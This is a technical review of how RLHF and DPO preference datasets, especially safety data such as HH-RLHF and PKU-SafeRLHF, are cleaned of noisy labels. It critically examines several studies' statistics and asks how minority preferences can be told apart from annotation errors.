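Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare each policy with the one trained on uncleaned data, using 200 prompts. Their "win-tie" rate counts ties as wins, so two equally good policies would get a rate above 50%. Flipping the labels that most of the committee flagged in PKU-SafeRLHF halved the average score but still gave a win-tie rate of 55%.

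### How much to remove

Yeh and Li put the best removal rate at 20 to 30%, which they note is close to earlier estimates of noise in HH-RLHF. Their average scores for the reward-gap detector only loosely support that range.

| Dataset | None removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
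| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

On UltraFeedback, every removal worsened the score, and larger removals worsened it more. On the other datasets, the score rose and fell without a clear peak. Win-tie rates were best at 20 or 30% removal on three of the four datasets, but the problem with ties affects these rates.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, found a much lower optimum when they removed pairs for safety reasons. They trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features that people can often interpret. From 16,384 features, they selected 32 that differed strongly between preferred and rejected responses and that GPT-4o rated as closely related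 to safety. One, for example, is active when a response declines to give illegal guidance.

Shi and colleagues gave each preference pair a safety score, removed the lowest-scoring pairs, retrained the reward models and measured their accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench. To score a pair, they subtracted the activity of unsafe features from that of safe features for each response and divided the difference by the response's length. They then subtracted the rejected response's result from the preferred one's.

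| Share removed | 1B, by safety score | 1B, at random | 3B, by safety score | 3B, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.30 | 92.30 | 94.86 | 94.86 |
| 2% | 93.06 | 92.57 | 95.41 | 94.59 |
| 4% | 94.20 | 92.97 | 96.46 | 94.32 |
| 6% | 93.33 | 92.03 | 95.56 | 94.73 |
| 8% | 93.38 | 92.84 | 95.95 | 94.73 |
| 10% | 93.42 | 91.22 | 95.76 | 94.05 |

Accuracy peaked at 4% removal in both models, then fell by almost a point and levelled off above its starting value. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of "informative yet rare boundary cases". They don't report testing this explanation, for example by reading the removed pairs or putting some of them back.

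The drop of 0.9 points may be due to chance, since it amounts to six or seven of the 740 pairs in the safety part of RewardBench. In the smaller model, random removal produced a similar drop between 4 and 6%, although it doesn't single out boundary cases. The best removal rate also varies with the settings. With features from an earlier layer of the smaller model, accuracy was highest at 8 and 10% removal, and with half as many features in the autoencoder, it was highest at 8%. For the larger model at 8% removal, another table in the paper gives 94.83 instead of 95.95, which would leave no gain.

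Still, the safety score can penalise correct labels. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred response gives writing advice, while the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning living beings. The pair scores −1.39 because a refusal activates the safe features even when it is based on a misunderstanding. Another pair, about making an animated GIF from a cartoon for personal use, scores −3.94 for the same reason. Shi and colleagues don't say whether these pairs were removed, but RewardBench includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so removing many such preferences would probably have lowered the safety accuracy.

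### How many flagged labels are wrong

Yeh and Li had no verified labels, so they couldn't count how many correct ones each method removed. Min and colleagues checked some flagged labels by hand. They used influence functions to rank original HH-RLHF labels, with a validation set in which the better response was always the shorter one. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, then judged the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the labels. The team repeated the test with a validation set of less sycophantic responses.

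| Pairs reviewed | Label wrong | Label correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random, length data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most suspect, sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random, sycophancy data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The method finds wrong labels far more often than chance, but removing the 100 most suspect pairs in the length test would also delete 38 correct labels. Flipping all 100 labels instead would correct 47 and make 38 correct ones wrong. These pairs are the most suspect 0.7% of the dataset, and the share of wrong labels is probably lower further down the ranking.

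The choice of validation set strongly affects which labels look wrong. When Min and colleagues used validation pairs in which the longer response was better, the AUC for detecting the length-biased label flips they had added fell from 0.80 to 0.20, meaning the detector usually ranked unflipped labels as more suspect than flipped ones. Anyone who uses this method to clean safety data therefore needs to decide in advance what a good safety preference looks like and have examples of it.

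Min and colleagues also flipped suspect labels and retrained the reward model. In the length experiment, where they had corrupted 6.56% of the labels, they flipped the most suspect 9.84%. Accuracy rose from 49.9 to 64.1% on validation pairs whose better response was shorter, and fell from 44.9 to 38.1% on the rest. Weighted by the number of pairs, overall accuracy rose from 47 to 49%, no better than guessing. The model trained on the original labels also reached only 49%. The experiment therefore shows a shift towards shorter responses, but not an overall improvement. The sycophancy experiment is more encouraging, with overall accuracy rising from 64 to 70%, although on only 321 pairs.

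Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had more success with flipping in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained reward models on 26 million of the 40 million public preference pairs they collected. People checked a small part of the data, using search engines, code execution and other tools. For most of the rest, a reward model first predicted which response was better. The pair stayed if the prediction matched the recorded label. Otherwise, several language models judged it again, with similar human-checked pairs as examples.

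Adding discarded pairs with their labels flipped raised the average score of an eight-billion-parameter reward model on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Accuracy on a test of choosing harmless responses rose from 82.8% to 86.6%. The larger amount of data is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because in an earlier experiment 12 million additional uncurated pairs hardly helped. The result may differ from Yeh and Li's because of the extra check before flipping, or because Liu and colleagues trained reward models instead of DPO policies.

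The quality of the check made a large difference. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models without human examples raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. In a separate comparison of human checks, the score rose from 71.0 by 0.4 points when reviewers saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had detailed guidelines and tools. The gain of 0.4 may be chance, because the same people reviewed a different set of pairs each time, and reward models trained on these sets before the review had differed by up to 0.6 points. The automatic check may work less well than average for unusual prompts, since there may be no similar human-checked pairs to use as examples.

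### The safer of two unsafe responses

To find out why cleaning with GPT-4o worked less well than cleaning with the committee majority, Yeh and Li read 50 HH-RLHF pairs that only GPT-4o had flagged and 50 that only the committee majority had flagged. The two methods usually disagreed when the responses were similar in quality, particularly when the prompt asked for something harmful and both responses complied. Yeh and Li argue that GPT-4o has to pick one response and so keeps such a pair about half the time, while the committee's votes are mixed, which makes removal more likely.

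Mixed votes would make removal less likely. The committee removes a pair only if at least four of its six models contradict the label, which would happen 34% of the time if each model's vote were an independent coin toss. If the committee removed more than half of these pairs, its models must have tended to favour the response the annotator rejected.

Yeh and Li consider removing these pairs an improvement because training on harmful responses does damage. This is plausible for their first training step, in which the policy imitates the preferred response. But the label may still correctly compare the two responses. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the preferred response is meant to be the less harmful of the two, and the cocaine and hidden-camera labels that Hölder-DPO flagged fit that rule.

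Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, filtered two safety datasets much more aggressively, keeping only pairs in which GPT-4o-mini classified the preferred response as safe and the rejected one as unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs), it classified the preferred response as unsafe in 82.2% of pairs and the rejected response as safe in 2.1%. In HH-RLHF (49,388 pairs), the corresponding figures were 6.6% and 87.2%.

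| Judgement of the two responses | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe preferred to unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe preferred to safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only about 0.3% of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels rank an unsafe response above a safe one under Kumar and colleagues' own classification, although they describe the labels as "effectively inverted". In most of the other discarded pairs, both responses are unsafe, and the annotator may well have identified the less harmful one. In HH-RLHF, most discarded pairs have two safe responses, which people can still compare for helpfulness.

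Small shares such as 0.3% could also result from classification errors. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels on 200 responses from trained policies, not on the dataset pairs. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of the responses, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses that it labelled safe.

A preference label may count as noise because it is flipped, because both responses are bad examples to imitate, or because the annotator judged helpfulness when the developer wanted a judgement of safety. Cleanlab flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, while Kumar and colleagues' filter discarded 84%.

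How to treat a flagged label depends on the kind of noise and on what the developer is training. Flipping is right only when the label marks the worse response as better. Pairs in which both responses are unsafe are poor examples to imitate, but they can be useful to a reward model, which has to score many unsafe responses during reinforcement learning and should rank the less harmful ones higher. Whether such pairs are useful for DPO is less clear, because its loss depends only on how the two responses compare. Kumar and colleagues trained their DPO policies on the filtered pairs, so their main results can't show whether the filter helped.

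### Rare prompts in an average score

Suppose 1% of test prompts concern a particular danger, and cleaning removes nearly all the training pairs about it. If accuracy on those prompts falls from 90% to 50%, average accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, about half the change that Shi and colleagues attribute to lost boundary cases. Yeh and Li measure win rates on 200 random prompts. A sample of that size would include about two prompts about the danger on average, and 13% of such samples would include none.

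Shi and colleagues reversed the labels of the 0.5% of pairs that most strongly favoured safe responses, roughly 500 pairs. In the smaller reward model, accuracy on safety fell from 92.3% to 83.1%, while accuracy on ordinary chat went from 89.4% to 89.1%. When they reversed 5%, safety accuracy fell to 71.8% and chat accuracy rose to 91.3%. Removing these pairs would presumably do less damage than reversing them, but a developer who looked only at chat accuracy would miss the damage in either case.

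A single safety score can hide differences between types of harm too. Kumar and colleagues measured how often policies gave harmful responses to each type of prompt. For ordinary DPO, the rate was 29.7% in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, and 16.5% in more common categories. For example, malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts, and the policies responded harmfully to 24.2% of the test prompts about them. Rarity isn't the only factor, since prompts about child sexual abuse were even rarer and produced no harmful responses. The comparison covers only the filtered data, so it can't show whether filtering made any category rarer.

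Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, but their benchmark doesn't measure this. A developer could count the removed pairs in each category and test each category separately, although small categories need more test prompts than a random sample provides. With 20 prompts, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of almost seven percentage points.

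## Why a minority preference can look like a flipped label

Counting the removed pairs in each category doesn't show how many were mislabeled. Often the recorded labels aren't enough to determine this, no matter how many there are.

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache. Response A gives the usual dose. Response B gives the same dose but first asks about liver disease and alcohol. Among many labels on this pair, 90% favour A. Perhaps 10% of annotators prefer B, or perhaps everyone prefers A and random slips reverse 10% of the labels. In both cases, each label from a randomly chosen annotator independently favours A with probability 0.9, so any number of labels from different people has the same distribution. Labels from more people would make the estimate of the 90% more precise but would not help distinguish the two explanations.

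### Asking the same person twice

Asking each person a second time separates the two cases. If preferences are stable and nobody makes a mistake, everyone gives the same answer twice. If the labels for B are random flips with a 10% chance of error per answer, a person's two answers agree only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.9^2+0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time.

A third possibility is that 80% of people prefer A and the other 20% have no preference but choose at random because the form requires an answer.

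| Cause of the 90/10 split | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier answer | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people prefer B | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Random flips of 10% of labels | 82% | 82% | 0% |
| 20% of people have no preference | 82% | 90% | 20% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result. Code a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, and consider each person's average answer over many repetitions of the same question. The variance of these averages across people, $\tau$, measures lasting disagreement. If $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the chance that two different people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one person gives two different answers, then

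$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In the table, this gap is 18 percentage points for the real minority, zero for the flips and 8 points for the coin tosses. With only one anonymous label per person, no test can guarantee telling such cases apart with an error rate below 50%. Repeated questions reveal $\tau$, and a "no preference" option reveals how many people were guessing. A developer needs both methods to measure lasting disagreement separately from guessing.

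The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent draws from the same tendencies. An annotator who remembers the first answer will repeat it more often than this assumption predicts. Real preferences are also less settled than in the first row. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every mismatch came from random flips of settled preferences, each answer would have a 20% chance of being wrong. That probably overstates the error, because the scale included "about the same" and the choices marked "slightly better" had low consistency, so many of the changed answers were probably close calls.

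Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response costs less than asking them twice, but their answers only weakly predict whether another annotator will agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a correlation of 0.30 between the strength some annotators reported and another annotator's agreement with them, across 57,566 votes in the HelpSteer3 dataset.

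Asking annotators the same question twice separates lasting differences from passing ones, but that doesn't quite separate preferences from errors. An annotator who misunderstood the guidelines will make the same mistake twice, and the formula will count it as lasting disagreement. The Bradley-Terry model also treats an annotator's choice as partly random, so if everyone shared the same scores, every choice of the less popular response would be passing, and a repeat test would group these legitimate choices with the flips.

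### What annotator identities add

Few developers can afford to have many people label the same comparison twice. The simulations by Saravanan and colleagues used 512 anonymous labels per comparison, plus up to 64 repeated labels, while most preference datasets have one to five labels per comparison.

If the dataset records who gave each label, a developer can look at how the same person labelled similar pairs. Suppose an annotator has labelled 20 pairs in which only one response includes a safety warning, and most people prefer the response without it. If each label has a 20% chance of error, an annotator who shares the majority preference will favour the warning about four times, and one who prefers warnings will do so about 16 times. Only about three in 1,000 annotators with the majority preference would favour it ten times or more. Twenty labels are therefore nearly always enough to tell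 the two kinds of annotator apart, though a single label is weak evidence.

Some evidence suggests that annotators have stable habits. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four people labelled how pairs of sentences were logically related, and they differed in how often they used each label and how they explained their choices. These were not preference labels, though, and a stable habit can come from reading the instructions differently.

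Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turn the same idea into a training method. They train a model on pairs of different comparisons, each pair labelled by one person, to predict the chance that a person makes a given pair of choices. They then give the model the same comparison twice. If $p$ is a person's chance of choosing B, the predicted chance of choosing B both times estimates the average of $p^2$ across people. Subtracting the square of the average $p$ leaves the variance of $p$, which is $\tau/4$. The method therefore estimates lasting disagreement without asking anyone the same question twice. They also prove that M-estimators, which include most practical training methods, can't consistently estimate the underlying spread of preferences from anonymous labels.

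The estimate depends on the model generalising correctly from different comparisons to identical ones. Counting an annotator's choices by hand also requires judgement, because someone must decide which pairs raise the same issue, just as density weighting requires deciding which cases are similar. Both approaches have the least evidence for rare prompts. If an annotator has seen only one question about overdoses, there are no other choices on that subject to compare it with.

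### How often annotators disagree, and why

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets with several labels per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The public versions contained only combined labels, and the public version of HelpSteer2 also left out pairs with high disagreement, so the team obtained and released the individual annotations. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

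These rates don't show that the disagreement is genuine, because modest random error could produce similar ones. If everyone preferred the same response and 10% of labels flipped at random, four annotators would disagree on 34% of pairs and three on 27%. The comparison is rough because of ties and the exclusion of slight preferences.

The stronger evidence comes from reading the pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed the causes of the divergence. Three of them then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset with one or more of these causes.

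| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
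| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. The examples make this plausible, but pairs on which everyone agrees often differ in length and format too. The table therefore shows that the responses differed in ways annotators could disagree about, but not that these differences were the reason for their choices. Repeat judgements on the same pairs would test the conclusion more directly.

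You can't tell which pairs are contested from a reward model's margin. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B on each dataset and used small margins to predict substantial disagreement. Their Bradley-Terry models had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. If a model's margin is large on a contested pair, a minority label has the same large residual as a flipped label, so a redescending loss would give little weight to either.

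Their alternative predicts both the average score for each response and how much people's scores vary around it. This raised the AUC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with almost no change in accuracy. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the whole distribution of ratings reached 0.65. That is better than the margin but too weak to decide how to treat individual labels.

### Down-weighting errors and unusual tastes together

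Some methods don't try to distinguish minority preferences from flipped labels. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) count both annotation errors and "valid but niche preferences" as minority labels, and reduce the weight of both. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, trains image generators on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

In one example, 25 people saw two images made for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat". Eighteen preferred the left image, but the label in Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of image preferences, favours the right one. The other seven agreed with the label, so there is little reason to call it a mistake.

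Adaptive-DPO compares the current model with running averages of its earlier versions. Let $\ell_j$ be the DPO margin for a pair under copy $j$ of $M$, before multiplying by $\beta$. The method computes

$$c = 1-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sigma(\rho\,\ell_j), \qquad v = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(\ell_j-\bar\ell)^2, \qquad W=\frac{1}{1+k\,c\,v},$$

where $\rho$ and $k$ are constants and $\bar\ell$ is the average of the $\ell_j$. The first quantity, $c$, is large when the copies contradict the label, and $v$ is large when they differ from one another. $W$ is the pair's training weight. A further term asks for a larger margin on labels that look reliable, but it adds little.

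The paper calls $c$ "intra-annotator confidence" and $v$ "inter-annotator stability", although neither uses any information about annotators. Both describe versions of one model, so the formula can't distinguish an error from an unusual taste. Because the formula multiplies $c$ by $v$, a label that every version contradicts by the same amount has a $v$ of zero and keeps its full weight, even though such consistent contradiction should be the clearest sign of an error. In practice, the versions probably differ most on pairs whose margins have moved furthest during training, which would reduce this problem.

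Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic and scored its images with ImageReward, a model of human image preferences.

| Share of labels flipped | DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Even with 30% of labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO did on the original data. With 20% flipped, the share of flipped labels rose with the product $cv$, so the measure detects random errors to some degree. The team did not check whether it also detects genuine minority tastes. About three quarters of Adaptive-DPO's advantage at 30% flips was already present without added flips. The team attributes this to minority labels in the original dataset, but we can't tell from the score how many of those labels were mistakes. We also can't tell whether the seven people who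 preferred the right-hand image are worse off, because the score measures typical taste.

If a generator makes one image and knows nothing about the viewer, it is reasonable to serve the majority, since the left image would please 18 of the 25 people. That doesn't require giving less weight to the seven who preferred the right image. A model trained on all 25 labels would already rank the left image higher, and down-weighting the minority would only exaggerate the preference, as it did with the 70/30 split.

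Down-weighting is easier to justify when a pair has only one label. If that label comes from one of the seven, the model may learn something about images in general that most people would dislike. The method in effect lets what the model learned from other pairs outweigh that label. This is reasonable for questions of taste on common subjects, where the other pairs are informative, but riskier for an unusual danger, since the other pairs may teach the model very little about it.

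### The case for keeping minority labels

Counting labels ignores how much the outcome matters to each person. Suppose one response to a sad message makes a joke about self-harm. Nine people in ten slightly prefer the joke to a plain reply, by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the tenth prefers the plain reply by ten points. They would choose the joke 66% of the time, and a reward model trained on those choices would score it higher, but the average score across people favours the plain reply by 0.1 points.

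Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everyone should maximise this average, and prove that no method can learn the resulting ranking from anonymous labels. Their argument requires scores to be comparable across people. Under Bradley-Terry, a ten-point difference between two responses means that a person almost always chooses the same one, which they may do even if the other wouldn't hurt them badly. Still, discarding the tenth person's labels removes any chance of learning whether it would.

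If each group of annotators labels every pair, training only on the unanimous pairs recovers the average of the groups' scores. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than for B are the product of the groups' separate odds, so their score differences add up. A group that strongly prefers B will almost never vote for A, so it can effectively veto a unanimous vote for A. Removing pairs on which groups disagree is therefore very different from removing only the minority's labels, which would keep the majority's choice in the training data.

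Shirali and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the average score rose from 89.6% with ordinary training to 93.9% for separate reward models, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO policies. The team created the unanimous labels by sampling the simulated groups' choices until they agreed, which isn't possible with real annotators.

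People may also find several responses acceptable, and a forced choice hides this. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people rating each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support, so keeping only the most popular one would discard others that most raters accepted. One discarded response interpreted a village proverb as a gentle cultural invitation, while the winning one gave practical advice. The paper opens with the example of Malaysia's independence date, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

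The 79% is weaker evidence of hidden agreement than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more responses would have had majority support on about 80% of prompts. The written reasons suggest that participants weren't choosing at random, but the 79% alone doesn't establish that they shared a view. They did accept more than one response in 70% of the 321 judgements.

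Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and an ordinary one wouldn't completely discard the less popular response. If two responses are equally acceptable and annotators choose between them at random, Bradley-Terry gives them similar scores. The minority preference is lost when someone reduces the labels to a single winner before training, or when a weighting rule treats the less common choice as an error.

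### Inconsistent annotators and harm ratings

Using repeated questions to find and remove careless annotators is not always a neutral way to clean the data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts became stricter overall because less consistent annotators tended to give milder ratings (correlation −0.65).

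One annotator gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to nearly the same request in different technical wording. A developer wouldn't want to train on that 0. If many permissive ratings arise this way, the majority understates the danger, and the stricter annotators' labels are worth keeping even though they look like outliers.

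Part of the correlation may come from the rating scale, though. Someone who rates nearly everything at 95 will look consistent whether or not the ratings are thoughtful. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also change some close verdicts, so the 18.6% is hard to interpret without that comparison. And if some people sincerely consider borderline prompts harmless but apply that view unevenly, the filter removes their permissive opinion along with careless ratings.

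Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Their harm data are ratings of single prompts, and the results may differ for preference pairs.

### What annotators are for

Even knowing exactly who holds which preference wouldn't tell us whether a dissenting label is an error. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this depends on the annotators' role. They may extend the developer's judgement to more cases, provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The examples below are Coyne's, applied to a case where one annotator in ten dissents.

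| Role of annotators | Example | The dissenting label |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | An error if the developer would have chosen differently |
| Give evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | An error if the annotator is wrong about the dose |
| Give evidence about community views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Part of what the developer wants to measure |
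| Exercise authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | A legitimate vote, even if it loses |

Existing datasets differ in whether they treat disagreement as error or as evidence. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and selected annotators partly by agreement with their own judgements, so dissent from those judgements was an error by design. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement, which Coyne classes as seeking evidence. Many of the cleaning methods in this field are tested on HH-RLHF, so they treat some of the variety its makers hoped would be valuable as noise.

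When annotators judge a matter of fact, outvoting the dissenter is often sensible, because a majority of independent annotators is more reliable than one person if each is right more often than not. That condition can fail on specialised safety questions. If a pharmacist prefers the paracetamol response with the extra questions and the other nine annotators just like shorter answers, the least common label may be the most informative, but neither its residual nor its density shows the annotator's profession.

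In one MultiPref example, the user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other explains that physical discipline isn't acceptable. An annotator comparing them might consider whether such discipline harms animals, which is a question of fact; whether people find the list offensive, which depends on the community; or whether the model should refuse, which may be the developer's decision. A single preference label combines these questions, so two annotators can disagree because they answered different ones. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements on separate qualities.

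Automated judges may favour one side in such cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that, on MultiPref pairs where people disagreed about complying or refusing, a language-model judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Some of these requests may be harmless, such as one asking for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. But a developer who used this judge to find wrong labels would flag labels favouring refusal far more often than labels favouring compliance.

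Some developers want the reverse, a model that refuses if anyone thinks it should. Under that policy a single dissenting label decides the outcome, even if it is a random error. With four annotators and a 10% flip rate, at least one label would wrongly favour refusal on 34% of the prompts that everyone considers harmless. Asking each dissenter again and counting only repeated answers would cut this to about 4%. It would also lose about one in ten of the sincere objections recorded in the first round, because random error can flip the second answer too. Asking again would not catch an annotator who misunderstood the policy both times.

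## Telling a small group from scattered or coordinated errors

Developers usually can't question annotators after a dataset is finished, but they can check which prompts have unusual labels. Random flips occur on every topic, while the labels of a group that disagrees with the majority only on certain prompts cluster on those prompts. This check can't distinguish errors from the preferences of people whose tastes differ on all topics, because their anonymous labels are just as scattered.

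### Sixty pairs among ten thousand

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, each with one response that answers directly and one that first asks a safety question. Everyone prefers the direct answer on 9,940 everyday pairs and the safety question on the other 60, which are about drug interactions. Random errors then flip 20% of the labels in each group, which is 1,988 everyday labels and 12 drug-interaction labels.

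The table shows the share of similar pairs that have the same label in two cases. In the first, the features isolate the rare topic, so each pair's neighbours are all the other pairs on its topic. In the second, the features mix the topics completely.

| Recorded label | Number | Neighbours that agree, topic isolated | Neighbours that agree, topics mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, correct | 7,952 | 80% | 80% |
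| Everyday, flipped | 1,988 | 20% | 20% |
| Rare topic, correct | 48 | 80% | 20% |
| Rare topic, flipped | 12 | 19% | 80% |

If the features isolate the topic, weighting by agreement works as well for the rare pairs as for the everyday ones. If they mix the topics, the 48 correct labels are indistinguishable from the 1,988 everyday flips, and removing poorly supported labels would delete those 48 and keep the 12 errors.

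In between, if a share $m$ of a rare pair's neighbours are on its own topic, a share of about $0.2 + 0.6m$ support a correct label. A correct label therefore has a majority only when more than half of the neighbours are on the pair's topic. Even with perfect features, this is impossible if the method uses too many neighbours. The topic has only 59 other pairs, so correct labels lose their majority with 118 or more neighbours.

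Smaller groups are also harder to tell from random errors. The chance that random errors flip at least 48 of 60 given everyday labels is about 3 in $10^{23}$, so they can't plausibly explain the rare group. For five similar pairs, the chance that all five labels are flips is 0.00032. But the everyday pairs contain nearly 2,000 such groups of five, and the chance that at least one consists entirely of flips is about half. A genuine preference with only five pairs could therefore be mistaken for random errors.

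These figures assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. But *CleanRM* (2026) notes that labels vary more for some choices, such as one between practical help and empathy. If annotators misread one kind of prompt in the same way, their errors also form a group.

### Clustering the gradients

Some training methods give high-loss examples more weight, on the theory that they come from a neglected minority, while others discard them as errors. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, point out that minority examples can't be distinguished from errors by their loss alone. In the example above, a model that has learned to prefer direct answers gives the same loss to the 48 correct labels and the 1,988 flips.

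Their method, GraSP, uses the gradient of the loss instead. For a logistic classifier, this gradient is the example's features multiplied by the residual, and the gradient for a preference pair has much the same form. Examples that the model predicts well therefore move towards zero, while those it predicts badly stay roughly where they were. This separates a small group that the model gets wrong from the majority.

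GraSP looks for such groups with DBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm from 1996. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, and any point with at least that many others within the radius is a core point. DBSCAN starts a cluster at one core point, adds the core points within its radius, and repeats this from each newly added core point until it finds no more. Other points within the radius of a core point join its cluster. DBSCAN treats the remaining points as outliers.

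GraSP subtracts the class average from each gradient, then runs DBSCAN within each class, using the angle between gradients as the distance. It discards the outliers and trains a new classifier to minimize the highest group loss.

Zeng and colleagues compared the clusters with the true groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. The Waterbirds dataset contains photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, and waterbirds on land are rare in it. COMPAS contains criminal records, and CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not.

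| Dataset | DBSCAN on features | DBSCAN on gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic points, 5% of labels flipped | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Waterbirds | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| CivilComments | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The gain on Waterbirds is large partly because DBSCAN did so badly on the features. K-means, which divides data into a chosen number of clusters, scored 0.39 on the features and 0.72 on the gradients. On CivilComments, the only text dataset, gradients helped little and the match was poor.

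GraSP also raised accuracy on the worst-served group, but this evidence has problems. On the synthetic data with flips, worst-group accuracy rose from 53% with ordinary training to 80%. Every worst-group figure for the synthetic data is a multiple of one fifteenth, so the group probably had 15 test points, in which case GraSP classified four more of them correctly. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 47% to 68%. However, the paper reports the same accuracies for GraSP on CivilComments and on a corrupted version of Waterbirds, 67.98% for the worst group and 90.04% on average, so one pair is probably a copying error.

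The corrupted Waterbirds data would have been a good test of whether GraSP separates errors from minorities, but Zeng and colleagues don't report how many flipped or minority images DBSCAN discarded. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and only 56 waterbirds on land. The researchers flipped 2% of the labels, which mislabeled about 70 of those landbirds as waterbirds, so the false waterbirds on land outnumber the genuine ones.

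GraSP was designed for classification, and there seems to be no published test of it on preference pairs. It may not transfer easily, because the gradient for a pair depends on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so much of the information about the topic can cancel out. In the example, a flipped label on an everyday prompt and a correct label on a drug-interaction prompt both favour the response that asks a safety question, so their gradients may point the same way.

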